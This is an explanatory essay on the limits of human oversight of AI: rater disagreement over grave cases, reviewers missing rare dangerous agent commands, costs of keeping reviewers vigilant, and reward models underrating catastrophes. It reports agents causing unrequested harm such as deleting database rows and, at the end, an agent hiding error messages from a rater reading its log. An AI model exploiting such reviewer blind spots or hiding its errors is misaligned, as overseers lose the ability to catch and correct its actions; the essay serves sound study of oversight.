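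To find out whether intensity itself distorts forecasts, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to one of five levels of brief, harmless pain, such as a hand in cold water. Each volunteer would read a description, predict the pain and their mood an hour later, and then rate each as it occurred. Random assignment would keep the forecasts from influencing who felt the strongest pain. A sensible volunteer who was unsure what the top level felt like would guess towards the middle and seem to underestimate it, so half the volunteers would first get a few seconds' sample of their level. If the sample removed the error at the top level, unfamiliarity had caused it. If the error kept growing with each level even after the sample, the intensity of the pain would be distorting the forecasts. To study stronger pain than a laboratory may inflict, researchers could include patients already due for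 very painful treatment, such as the cleaning of burns.

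## Whether raters agree less about the gravest cases

When nobody can look up the right answer, AI developers often trust a rating more if several people give it. If people agreed less about graver cases, this check would fail where it matters most. Yeh and colleagues' annotators agreed more about harmlessness than about helpfulness, which hints that people agree more about graver cases. But a recent study of psychiatrists found some of the strongest disagreement over suicide.

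### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from four AI models. The models were replying to invented messages from people with mild, moderate or severe mental health problems. After a joint 90-minute training session, each psychiatrist scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and the severity of any harm it might cause. The psychiatrists did not know which model had written each answer.

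The reliability of a single rater, meaning the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised reliability only to between 0.22 and 0.56. The psychiatrists agreed least about "boundaries", which covered whether the AI was clear about its limits and about when to see a professional.

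Jafari and colleagues also measured how far each psychiatrist's rating was, on average, from the mean of all three. They call the result a "high-stakes paradox" because the psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide and self-harm than about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The last column of the table shows what each figure would mean if two psychiatrists always agreed and the third differed.

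| Answers | Average distance from the mean | Equivalent gap between one psychiatrist and the other two |
|---|---|---|
| About hallucinations | 0.602 | 1.35 points |
| About suicidal thoughts | 0.598 | 1.35 points |
| About self-harm | 0.566 | 1.27 points |
| About ADHD | 0.461 | 1.04 points |
| To users with severe problems | 0.552 | 1.24 points |
| To users with mild problems | 0.512 | 1.15 points |
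| To users with moderate problems | 0.497 | 1.12 points |

These gaps are small for something called a paradox. Suicide and ADHD differ by about a third of a point, hallucinations rank slightly above suicide, and disagreement was lower for moderate problems than for mild ones. If the researchers had picked suicide and ADHD in advance, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But the study's ten kinds of risk make 45 possible pairs, so a gap that large is more likely to appear by chance in at least one of them, and ADHD had the lowest figure of all.

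The ten answers the psychiatrists disagreed about most are better evidence. Seven concerned suicide or self-harm, although only a fifth of the sample did. But some of the seven may have been replies to similar messages.

"Severe" here describes the user's condition, not the harm an answer could do. Most of the answers were fairly harmless. The three psychiatrists' average ratings were 3.9, 4.3 and 4.7 on a severity scale where 5 meant no foreseeable harm. (Jafari and colleagues say the psychiatrist who averaged 4.7 saw the most harm, but by their own rubric that psychiatrist saw the least.) The study therefore shows how experts disagree about mostly acceptable answers to people who may be in danger, but it hardly tests whether they would recognise a dangerous answer.

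The shortage of bad answers also lowers reliability. Suppose disagreement between the psychiatrists adds a variance of 0.5 to the ratings. If the true quality of the answers has a variance of 0.1, reliability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17. If the researchers added enough terrible answers to raise the variance in quality to 1, reliability would be 0.67, even though the psychiatrists disagreed as much as before.

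### How widely people agree about crimes

Robinson and Kurzban (2007) argue in *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice* that people's intuitions about what offenders deserve for the central crimes (physical attacks, taking property and cheating in transactions) are specific and hold across demographic groups and cultures. They base this conclusion on earlier studies and new ones of their own. It contradicts a common assumption among criminal lawyers that people's views of what offenders deserve are vague and conflicting.

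*Judgments about Justice as a Human Universal*, a book chapter on this research, explains that people agree about which crimes deserve more blame but not about the exact sentence for each. It argues that this ranking still largely determines the sentences, because a limited range of punishments has to cover many distinguishable crimes. This works only if someone first sets the harshest penalty, since the same ranking fits a range that ends at ten years in prison and one that ends at execution. The mock jurors who ranked cases alike but set erratic dollar awards had no fixed point of this kind.

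Braman, Kahan and Hoffman argued in *Some Realism About Punishment Naturalism* (2009) that many studies contradict the claim that people broadly share detailed intuitions about most crimes, and that judgments of wrongdoing vary significantly between cultural groups. Robinson, Jones and Kurzban conceded in *Realism, Punishment, and Reform* (2010) that their earlier wording had not been careful enough. Braman and colleagues replied in *A Core of Agreement* (2010), where they quote their opponents as saying that the research used factors "upon which we judged there was high agreement".

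That admission weakens the finding a good deal, because if the core of crime is defined as whatever people agree about, they agree about it by definition. *Disagreements about Justice* (Robinson, 2013) later reported two studies in which agreement broke down as the cases moved towards matters that depend more on culture. It is still informative that people from different backgrounds rank many ordinary crimes alike. An AI agent that steals money probably falls within the core, while a chatbot that sounds condescending probably does not.

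High agreement about a ranking also doesn't show that people agree more about its gravest items, because items as far apart as murder and shoplifting are easy to rank. The psychiatrists, by contrast, were comparing hundreds of fairly similar answers.

### Noise, scale habits and values

Disagreement can come from noise, as when a tired rater gives an answer a 3 today and would give it a 4 tomorrow. It can come from scale habits, as when two raters see the same harm but one of them never uses the top score. Or it can come from values, when raters want different things from an AI. A simple model adds these together:

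rating = shared judgment + scale habit + values + noise

Hiring more raters reduces the effect of noise on the average rating, though it doesn't make any two raters agree. If the noise in one rating has a standard deviation of *σ*, the noise in the average of *n* independent ratings is *σ*/√*n*, so a hundred raters cut it to a tenth. Habits and values don't cancel this way, because nothing makes them average to zero. With more raters, the average increasingly reflects the typical habits and values of the people the developer recruits. If half of those people would always give an answer a 2 and the other half a 4, a very large panel will average close to 3, a score that none of them would give.

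Researchers can often tell these causes apart. A rater who scores the same item differently on two occasions is noisy. Differences in how raters use the scale change the scores but not the order of the items. If two raters consistently rank the items differently, they probably have different values or have understood the instructions differently.

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) clearly shows raters using the same scale differently. Four people with experience of disability rated 175 prompts about disability from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Their individual median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the twelve categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99.

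Jafari and colleagues could not measure noise directly, because each psychiatrist rated each answer only once. But noise could hardly explain the ratings for boundaries. One strict psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that another gave a 4.

In interviews, the strict psychiatrist wanted the AI to remind users that it was an AI and not a professional, since it cannot know how isolated they are or whom they could turn to. The lenient one mainly asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The third cared most about whether the user would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make them close the chat. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had incompatible clinical philosophies, which more training would not reconcile. They recommend that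 developers treat strong disagreement as a reason to make the AI more cautious or to add human review.

The rubric may have caused part of the disagreement over boundaries. A score of 4 required a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation to seek professional care where needed. Answers got a 2 if they had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that recommended seeing a doctor and made no diagnosis, but didn't say it came from an AI, fit neither description.

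In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish disagreement caused by ambiguous instructions from disagreement caused by differing values. Ambiguous instructions call for clearer wording, while differing values call for a discussion of whose views should count. The researchers argue that majority votes obscure this difference, but admit that the line is blurry because clarifying a rule often means making a value choice. In the psychiatrists' case, someone would have had to decide whether an AI must always say that it is an AI. Even a psychiatrist who disliked the resulting rule could probably then have applied it.

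### What larger sets of safety ratings show

In some larger datasets, raters seem to agree most at the extremes. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) compared 945 pairs of ratings on a four-point harm scale. Both raters chose "completely harmful" in 23.9% of the pairs and "completely safe" in 15.6%. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), raters who disagreed usually differed by one step, most often between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful".

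Both patterns depend on how often raters used each label, so they are weak evidence about whether raters agree less on grave cases. Two people who picked "completely harmful" at random half the time would both pick it in 25% of cases.

A fairer test has someone other than the raters grade the severity of the cases first. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Large panels of raters judged whether the last reply was safe, and experts separately graded many of the conversations from benign to extreme.

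*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) used these data to estimate how raters from different groups respond to greater harm. The chance that an Indigenous rater would call a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones. For white raters, it differed by only 11 percentage points. At 53%, Indigenous raters were almost evenly split on the extreme conversations, which is close to the most disagreement a yes-or-no question allows. This is some evidence that people can disagree more about graver cases, but only ten of the raters were Indigenous, and the evidence for a similar effect in other groups was weaker.

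The same project shows that raters can agree with each other and still be wrong, at least if the experts were right. For 350 of the conversations, Aroyo and colleagues compared the majority verdict of a large panel with an expert's label, which other experts had checked. The two differed in 34% of cases. In 30% the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse. The 104 raters who remained after the researchers removed careless ones had each judged every conversation, so random errors could have changed the majority verdict only where the vote was close. Most of the gap probably comes from different standards, or from harms that the experts could recognize and the crowd could not.

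Raters' backgrounds also influence how harmful they find AI-generated images, according to *Whose View of Safety?* (2025). In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) tested whether higher harm ratings from each demographic group reliably meant that an image was worse. Black raters seemed the least responsive to severity when measured against the other raters' scores, but not when measured against trained experts' labels. A developer who dismissed raters for disagreeing with the others could therefore lose people who are sensitive to harms the others miss.

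Latinx and East Asian raters distinguished the images experts had labeled safe from those labeled unsafe about as well as other groups did. But a one-point increase in their ratings was a less reliable sign that an image was worse. A yes-or-no question would not have revealed this difference, and a developer who needs to know how bad an image is would have to account for it.

### Agreeing on the harm and disputing the response

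The research on crime and the psychiatrist study are compatible if people agree that an outcome is grave but disagree about the right response to it. All three psychiatrists presumably think suicide is terrible, but they were rating what an AI should write to someone who is considering it. *Realism on Change in Moral Intuitions*, part of the legal debate between Robinson's and Braman's groups, similarly separates how wrong a crime is from the type and length of punishment it deserves.

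If this is right, disagreement should depend on how contested the response is, whatever the size of the harm. Kim and colleagues' data mostly fit. Pairs of annotators judged whether each of 525 AI answers was harmful, and their agreement averaged 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was among the highest for physical harm, such as telling a blind person to check an egg by touching the hot pan, but only 0.18 for "erasure", which means ignoring a disability where it is relevant. Yet the annotators had given the prompts about erasure some of the highest harm ratings, averaging 4.55 out of 5. Both categories had only ten prompts, so the comparison is rough.

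The same idea could explain why the psychiatrists' disagreement did not rise steadily with the severity of the user's condition, and why hallucinations ranked so high. Clinicians may well differ over how directly to contradict someone who hears voices. But this explanation is post hoc, and the study did not ask the psychiatrists to rate how grave each user's situation was.

If experts agree about harm, the psychiatrists' ratings of it should have been among the most reliable, but reliability was only 0.186 for the severity of harm and 0.161 for its likelihood. These figures are low partly because few of the answers were harmful. In raw points, the psychiatrists disagreed less about severity than about boundaries. The highest average distance from the mean for any model was 0.546 for severity, compared with 0.921 for boundaries, for GPT-5.

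The harm an answer does also depends on who reads it. One psychiatrist pointed out that raters have to imagine the user and may imagine different people. Two raters could agree about how bad a suicide would be and still disagree about whether a particular answer makes one more likely.

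## Noticing one dangerous action among many safe ones

People have to notice an AI agent's action before they can judge how bad it would be. People tend to miss targets more often when the targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have studied it in similar tasks, such as checking mammograms and luggage X-rays.

### What people miss when targets are rare

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

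Wolfe's group later had newly trained airport screeners look for guns, knives and bombs in X-rays of five sets of bags, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Weapons were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. The screeners did better on the fourth set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth, when weapons were rare again. So their performance depended partly on how often they had come to expect weapons.

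Experience doesn't remove the effect. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that expert readers missed 30% of cancers during clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancer was common. They did worse in the clinic even though patients' lives can depend on those readings, which suggests that high stakes don't make up for rarity. However, the two settings may have differed in other ways, such as how hurried the readers were.

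Some dangers are far rarer than 1%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An AI agent can do damage in many ways, so even if one prompt in a hundred is dangerous, any particular kind of danger may be much rarer.

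### How alert a reviewer should be

Missing more targets when they are rare is not always a mistake. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, shows when it is. Suppose each command looks more or less suspicious to a reviewer. Dangerous commands usually look more suspicious than safe ones, but the two ranges overlap, so the reviewer needs a threshold. The evidence ratio is how likely a dangerous command is to look this suspicious, divided by how likely a safe one is. As Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, shows, someone who wants the best average result should raise the alarm when

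evidence ratio > [(1 − prevalence) / prevalence] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

If half of all commands are dangerous and both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, it rises to 999. But if a miss is also 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.999, and an ideal reviewer would raise the alarm about as readily as in the first case.

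The table shows what this means for a fairly skilled reviewer when one command in 1,000 is dangerous. It assumes that the reviewer's suspicion follows one bell curve for safe commands and another for dangerous ones, with averages three standard deviations apart.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Threshold | Dangerous commands missed | Safe commands stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 999 | 79% | 0.007% |
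| 100 times | 10 | 23% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 times | 1 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 10,000 times | 0.1 | 1.2% | 23% |

On the same assumptions, an ideal searcher who considered a miss and a false alarm equally bad would miss about half of the targets at a prevalence of 1%. The people in Wolfe's experiment missed 30%, so they may have been behaving sensibly for a laboratory task where a miss mattered little. The same habits would be a serious error in someone guarding a hospital's records.

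A good reviewer can also look too cautious. In the third row, the reviewer stops about 70 safe commands for every dangerous one caught, and many people would relax long before the first real danger appeared. The table also shows why approval rates reveal little on their own. Users of Anthropic's coding agent refuse 3% of single prompts, a rate between those in the second and third rows. If they were refusing the right prompts, that rate would be about right for some assumptions about how much worse it is to miss a dangerous command than to stop a safe one.

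### Whether people adjust their threshold

People do change their threshold for reporting a target, but mostly in response to how rare targets are. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons between searches where about half of the images contained a target and searches where 1–30% did. When targets were rare, people required more evidence before reporting one. The difference was 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large. Their ability to tell targets from other objects hardly changed. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

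The true effect may be smaller, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, a common sign that unimpressive results went unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most of the studies set prevalence between 2% and 5%, so they provide little evidence about dangers that appear once in thousands of prompts.

Feedback made the shift larger, which complicates Kahneman and Klein's view that quick, clear feedback makes intuition trustworthy. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that no target was there. People correctly learn to expect none, so they raise their threshold for reporting one, but they don't learn how harmful a miss would be outside the laboratory.

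Reviewers of AI agents rarely get feedback on each decision, so laboratory studies that provide it may overstate the problem. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments with the opposite result, in which people sorting items without feedback began to include borderline examples of a category as clear ones became rare. A reviewer who never sees a real attack might similarly start to treat slightly odd commands as attacks, although studies of visual search have not reliably found this effect.

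People seem to take the consequences of a miss into account, but not enough to cancel the effect of rarity. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* varied how much people earned for different targets. They found rare targets more quickly and accurately when the rewards were unequal than when they were equal, but when rarity and reward had opposing effects, rarity had the stronger influence. Landy similarly concludes that people are poor at choosing the best threshold when one answer is much more common than the other.

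*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven ways Wolfe's group tried to reduce the misses, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that worked was interrupting the search with short bursts of frequent targets and feedback. It also produced more false alarms, as one would expect if the bursts made people more willing to report a target without helping them see better.

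A different explanation is that people stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. This could be hard to distinguish from a higher threshold for raising an alarm, because someone who answers "nothing there" while distracted also raises fewer alarms, both correct and false. The difference matters because asking reviewers to be more suspicious won't help if they aren't reading.

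### One dangerous command in a coding session

The most direct evidence about AI oversight comes from a trial that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it switched to automated checks. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission prompt. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

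The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same.

The testers did far worse than the people in Wolfe's experiment, who still found 70% of the targets when targets appeared only 1% of the time. Rarity is probably only part of the explanation, because Wolfe's participants knew that their job was to find targets, while the testers were trying to write software and the prompts interrupted them.

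Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused safe commands, so we cannot calculate how much of the problem was a high threshold for refusing and how much was a failure to tell dangerous commands from safe ones. A rough comparison suggests the second. The skilled reviewer in the table would catch 87% of dangerous commands while stopping 3% of safe ones, which is about the rate at which real users refuse prompts. If the testers refused safe commands at a similar rate, they could barely tell the two apart. Since the commands were clearly dangerous, the most likely explanation is that most testers did not read them.

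False alarms matter for the automated check as well, because a check that blocked every command would catch every dangerous one. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at one customer included a block, so the check lets most work through. Anthropic does not say how many of those blocks were mistakes.

Using the testers as a backup to the check would have helped very little. They refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed (5%), compared with 15% of those it caught. Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, instead of 89.0% with the check alone. Reviewers who saw only the doubtful cases might pay more attention, because dangerous commands would be more common among them, but the trial did not test this.

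There are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as the rate for all human review. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result, since its agent can work longer without interruption when nobody has to approve each step. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and an engineer protecting an employer's live database would probably read more carefully. But other features of the trial should have made the task easier. For example, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the danger was obvious.

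The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect who was still being tested, since testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. The fall is good evidence that attention fades if the dangerous prompt's position was random and every tester saw a similar number of prompts.

Many real users avoid the prompts, even though they do have something to lose. Anthropic reports that 62% had turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The agent caused harm that the user had not explicitly requested, and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated checks. This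 comparison is weaker evidence than the trial, because users chose which type of approval to use and may have used manual approval for riskier jobs.

Users' much higher rejection rate for plans (39%) shows that they don't approve everything by reflex. A plan is more likely than a single command to contain something worth changing, so reading it is useful more often. The rate doesn't show that users judge plans accurately, because nobody knows how many plans deserved rejection, and people often reject a plan because they want something else.

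The researchers did not compare commands that would do different amounts of damage, so the trial does not show whether people miss graver dangers more often than milder ones. Its results are evidence about rare interruptions and fading attention.

### Whether high stakes sharpen judgment

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested whether people do better when more depends on the answer. They had 1,236 college students in Nairobi answer two questions for a flat payment, then two questions of another kind for a possible bonus of either $1.30 or $130, which was more than a typical month's income for them. Those offered the larger bonus took about 40% longer, but did significantly better on only one of the six tasks.

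One of the tasks closely resembles judging an alarm about a rare danger. In one version, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a test detects 80% of cancers but gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer? Out of 1,000 women, about 8 with cancer and 95 without it would test positive, so the answer is about 7.8%. Most people give a much higher figure. Across this problem and a similar one about car accidents, 11% of students offered the small bonus came close to the right answer, compared with 8% of those offered the large one. This difference could easily be due to chance.

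The exception was a pair of questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, the bat costs 100 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many say 10, but the answer is 5. The larger bonus raised the share of correct answers from 38% to 48%. Enke and colleagues suggest that a large reward makes people less likely to go with their first impulse but doesn't teach them a method they don't know. The researchers and students they asked to predict the results expected much larger improvements.

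Recognizing a dangerous command is probably more like the bat-and-ball question than the cancer question, because someone who stops to think is likely to get it right. So the experiment does not rule out that high stakes help reviewers notice danger, even if they do little to help people estimate its likelihood. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* also suggests that motivation can reduce misses.

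Dan Ariely and colleagues (2009) studied "choking under pressure" and found that people offered very large rewards often performed worse at tasks such as throwing darts, fitting pieces into a frame and memorising sequences. But a reviewer who has just approved fifty harmless commands is more likely to be bored than nervous. Choking is more plausible once an emergency has begun and the reviewer has seconds to respond.

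In both experiments, the person who answered also won or lost the money. A reviewer of AI actions may lose nothing personally even if a mistake harms thousands of people, so the reviewer's incentive to avoid mistakes can be small.

### Correcting a mistake that is in plain sight

People can also fail to correct an AI when its errors are neither rare nor hidden. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8, and others saw one with only one correct answer, so the fair grade was 2. The researchers told some teachers that the suggestion came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI.

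When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were on average 1.39 points from the fair grade if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.59 points if they thought it came from an AI. After statistical adjustments, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the 1.39-point gap. When the suggested grade was too generous, it made no significant difference whether teachers thought it came from a colleague or an AI.

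An AI label therefore made teachers less likely to correct an error that hurt the student, but this effect was modest and smaller than their general failure to correct. Teachers could work out the fair grade by counting the correct answers, yet even those who thought they were checking a colleague's work ended up well over a point away from it. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the label's effect to teachers' belief that the AI was capable and responsible. But they also report that teachers rated the AI less favourably than the human colleague in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

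The effect can be much larger in medicine. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses judged how worried they should be about intensive-care patients. They did 53–67% better with an AI than alone when its predictions were most accurate, and 96–120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. Some of the misleading predictions were about patients the nurses could easily assess without help. The predictions seemed to change how the nurses thought about the patients, which extra effort would not necessarily prevent. The researchers did not think laziness was the cause.

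### Why vigilance costs more as AI improves

Even where effort would help, employers may find it expensive to motivate. As AI errors become rarer, people have to spend more effort checking work that is almost always correct, so employers have to pay more to keep them checking. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that reading a command carefully costs a reviewer ten cents' worth of effort and always reveals an error, and that the employer pays a bonus whenever the final decision is correct. Careful reading changes the outcome only when the AI has made a mistake, so it is worthwhile only if

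bonus × AI error rate > 10 cents

If the AI errs once in ten commands, a bonus of just over $1 is enough. If it errs once in 1,000, the bonus has to exceed $100, and the employer pays it for nearly every command.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the problem is general. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. More complicated rules might be cheaper. For a reviewer who is indifferent to financial risk, the minimum payment derived in the paper still has no upper limit, but it grows only with the logarithm of 1/*p*, so each tenfold fall in the error rate adds a fixed amount.

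The proof assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, and that their pay cannot fall below zero. In the example, a $100 fine for each missed error would create the same incentive at little cost to the employer, but people might not accept a job on those terms. Fear of dismissal and professional pride can have a similar effect, though Knowledge at Wharton warns that professional norms alone will not keep people attentive. It adds that an employer might rationally choose a less reliable AI because its more frequent errors keep people engaged.

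Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying people to catch them. If 5% of commands contain a planted error and each catch earns $2, careful reading earns an average of ten cents per command, however rarely the AI itself makes mistakes. Planting errors also makes them more common, which should make reviewers more willing to raise the alarm. The method depends on reviewers not being able to tell planted errors from real ones, and the people who plant the errors may not imagine the kind of mistake that would do the most damage.

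Bonuses can also lead people to rely too little on AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested bonuses that were larger where human judgment was likely to add the most. People and AI did better together, but the participants found the work more demanding, completed fewer tasks, and sometimes relied less on the AI when it was clearly better than they were.

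## How errors about extreme outcomes enter reward models

Errors in human judgment can do harm long before an agent asks anyone to approve a command. The reward model used to train the agent learns from comparisons that record which output a rater preferred but not by how much, so information about how severe a catastrophe would be can be lost before the agent's training begins.

### From choices to scores

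The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference *d* between two outputs' rewards into the probability that raters prefer the output with the higher reward. Training a reward model in effect inverts the formula, inferring *d* from raters' preferences. If raters prefer output A to output B with probability *p*, then *d* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Suppose raters prefer a safe output to a mildly harmful one 98% of the time and to a catastrophic one 99.5% of the time. The corresponding reward gaps are 3.9 and 5.3. The catastrophe might be a million times as bad as the mild harm, but its reward is only 1.4 points lower than the mild harm's.

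Now suppose a system that maximises expected reward can choose the safe output, with a reward of 0, or an action that earns 1 if it goes well but has a chance *q* of causing the catastrophe. The action has the higher expected reward if

(1 − *q*) × 1 − *q* × 5.3 > 0, so *q* < 1 / 6.3, or about 16%

If −3.9 were the right reward for the mild harm, the reward for a catastrophe a million times as bad should be −3.9 million, and the system should refuse any chance of catastrophe above about one in 3.9 million. The risk it accepts is more than 600,000 times that limit.

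Collecting more comparisons would not fix this, because raters sometimes press the wrong button. If they do this 1% of the time, no output can be expected to win more than 99% of its comparisons, so the reward gap cannot exceed ln 99, or about 4.6. Using more careful raters raises this limit only slowly.

| How often raters slip | Largest possible gap | Chance of catastrophe accepted for a gain of 1 |
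|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 2.9 | 25% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 7% |

If raters never slipped and always preferred the safe output, the formula would fit best with an infinite gap. The learned gap would then depend on regularisation, a penalty that developers add to stop scores from growing without limit. With *n* unanimous comparisons and a penalty of (*λ*/2)*d*<sup>2</sup> on a gap of *d*, training settles where *n* / (1 + e<sup>*d*</sup>) = *λd*. For 1,000 comparisons, the gap is 5.2 if *λ* is 1 and 9.3 if *λ* is 0.01. Developers choose *λ*, and its value has nothing to do with the harm. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) proposes a penalty that guarantees a finite gap, but this doesn't make the gap the right size.

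Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum describe the underlying mistake in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025). Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling error to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerously wrong advice. The formula gives both improvements the same gap because it treats how easily people can tell two outputs apart as a measure of how much the difference matters.

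Gaps in reward add up, so including outputs of intermediate severity could widen the range of scores. If raters compared eleven outputs of rising severity and preferred each one to the next 98% of the time, the first and last would be 39 points apart. The mathematical analysis in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) also supports comparing outputs that are fairly close in reward. But 39 is still far below a million, and it mostly reflects how many steps of severity people can distinguish.

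### When a correct ranking is enough

Underrating a catastrophe does no harm when every outcome is certain and the catastrophe always ranks last, as in the earlier choice between a certain blackout and certain extinction. This applies to best-of-N selection, a common use of reward models in which a model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. As Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?*, the result depends only on the order of the scores. Developers may need only a correct ranking for a chatbot that has to refuse a request for a nerve agent recipe.

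Agents, however, mostly choose between actions with uncertain results. Raters could compare such actions directly, for example by judging a plan with a 1% chance of wiping a database against a slower plan with no such risk. If they ranked every risky plan correctly, the reward model would not need an estimate of how bad the loss was. But the raters would have to weigh small probabilities against large losses themselves, which people do badly.

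A ranking also falls short when improving one answer makes another worse. Suppose one model gives better medical advice and another writes better poems. A developer who cares most about medicine and one who cares most about poetry would agree on which medical answer and which poem is better, so their comparisons would be identical. Any training method that uses only those comparisons has to pick the same model for both developers, and it will be the wrong model for one of them. Whitfill and Slocum use this kind of case to prove that no method can always find the best model from rankings alone. They also show that such trade-offs happen in practice. In one of their training runs, the fit to people's choices improved overall but got worse for 27% of the prompts.

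They propose asking raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and they collected about 25,000 pairs with these prices. In a small test where labellers could also say which of two whole models they preferred, training on prices correctly identified the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on choices. In full-scale training, using prices made the model better at the comparisons people valued most and worse at matters of style.

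The prices were for everyday chatbot answers. People pricing catastrophes might be as insensitive to scale as those who were asked about birds drowning, and a reward model trained on their prices would learn that insensitivity directly.

### Catastrophes missing from the data

Even a perfect ranking covers only the outputs people have compared. If one response in 100,000 is catastrophic, a set of 25,000 pairs of responses has a 61% chance of containing none.

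In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied a simplified model in which each response has its own independent reward. The best guess about the reward of a response that nobody has compared is then the average, however terrible the response is. They proved that the gain from training can grow no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root only from 2.5 to 3.6. When they used a large AI model in place of human raters, the results followed this curve closely.

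The curve still fit, though slightly less closely, when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. With more ratings, random mistakes in ordinary comparisons can average out, but those ratings provide little information about a kind of disaster that never appears among the rated answers. Real reward models generalise from similar responses, so they may give an unseen bomb recipe a low score because it resembles recipes that raters rejected. This generalisation may fail for an unfamiliar kind of catastrophe that doesn't resemble anything the raters saw.

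*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can stall near a bad output that scores above the model's current average, even if other outputs score higher. Giving an unfamiliar catastrophe a mediocre score can therefore be harmful early in training, when most outputs score lower.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

A catastrophe can also be in the data without the rater knowing. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an AI agent that installs software while a rater reads its log. The agent can hide error messages, so when the log shows nothing for a step, the rater doesn't know whether the agent skipped it or failed and hid the error.

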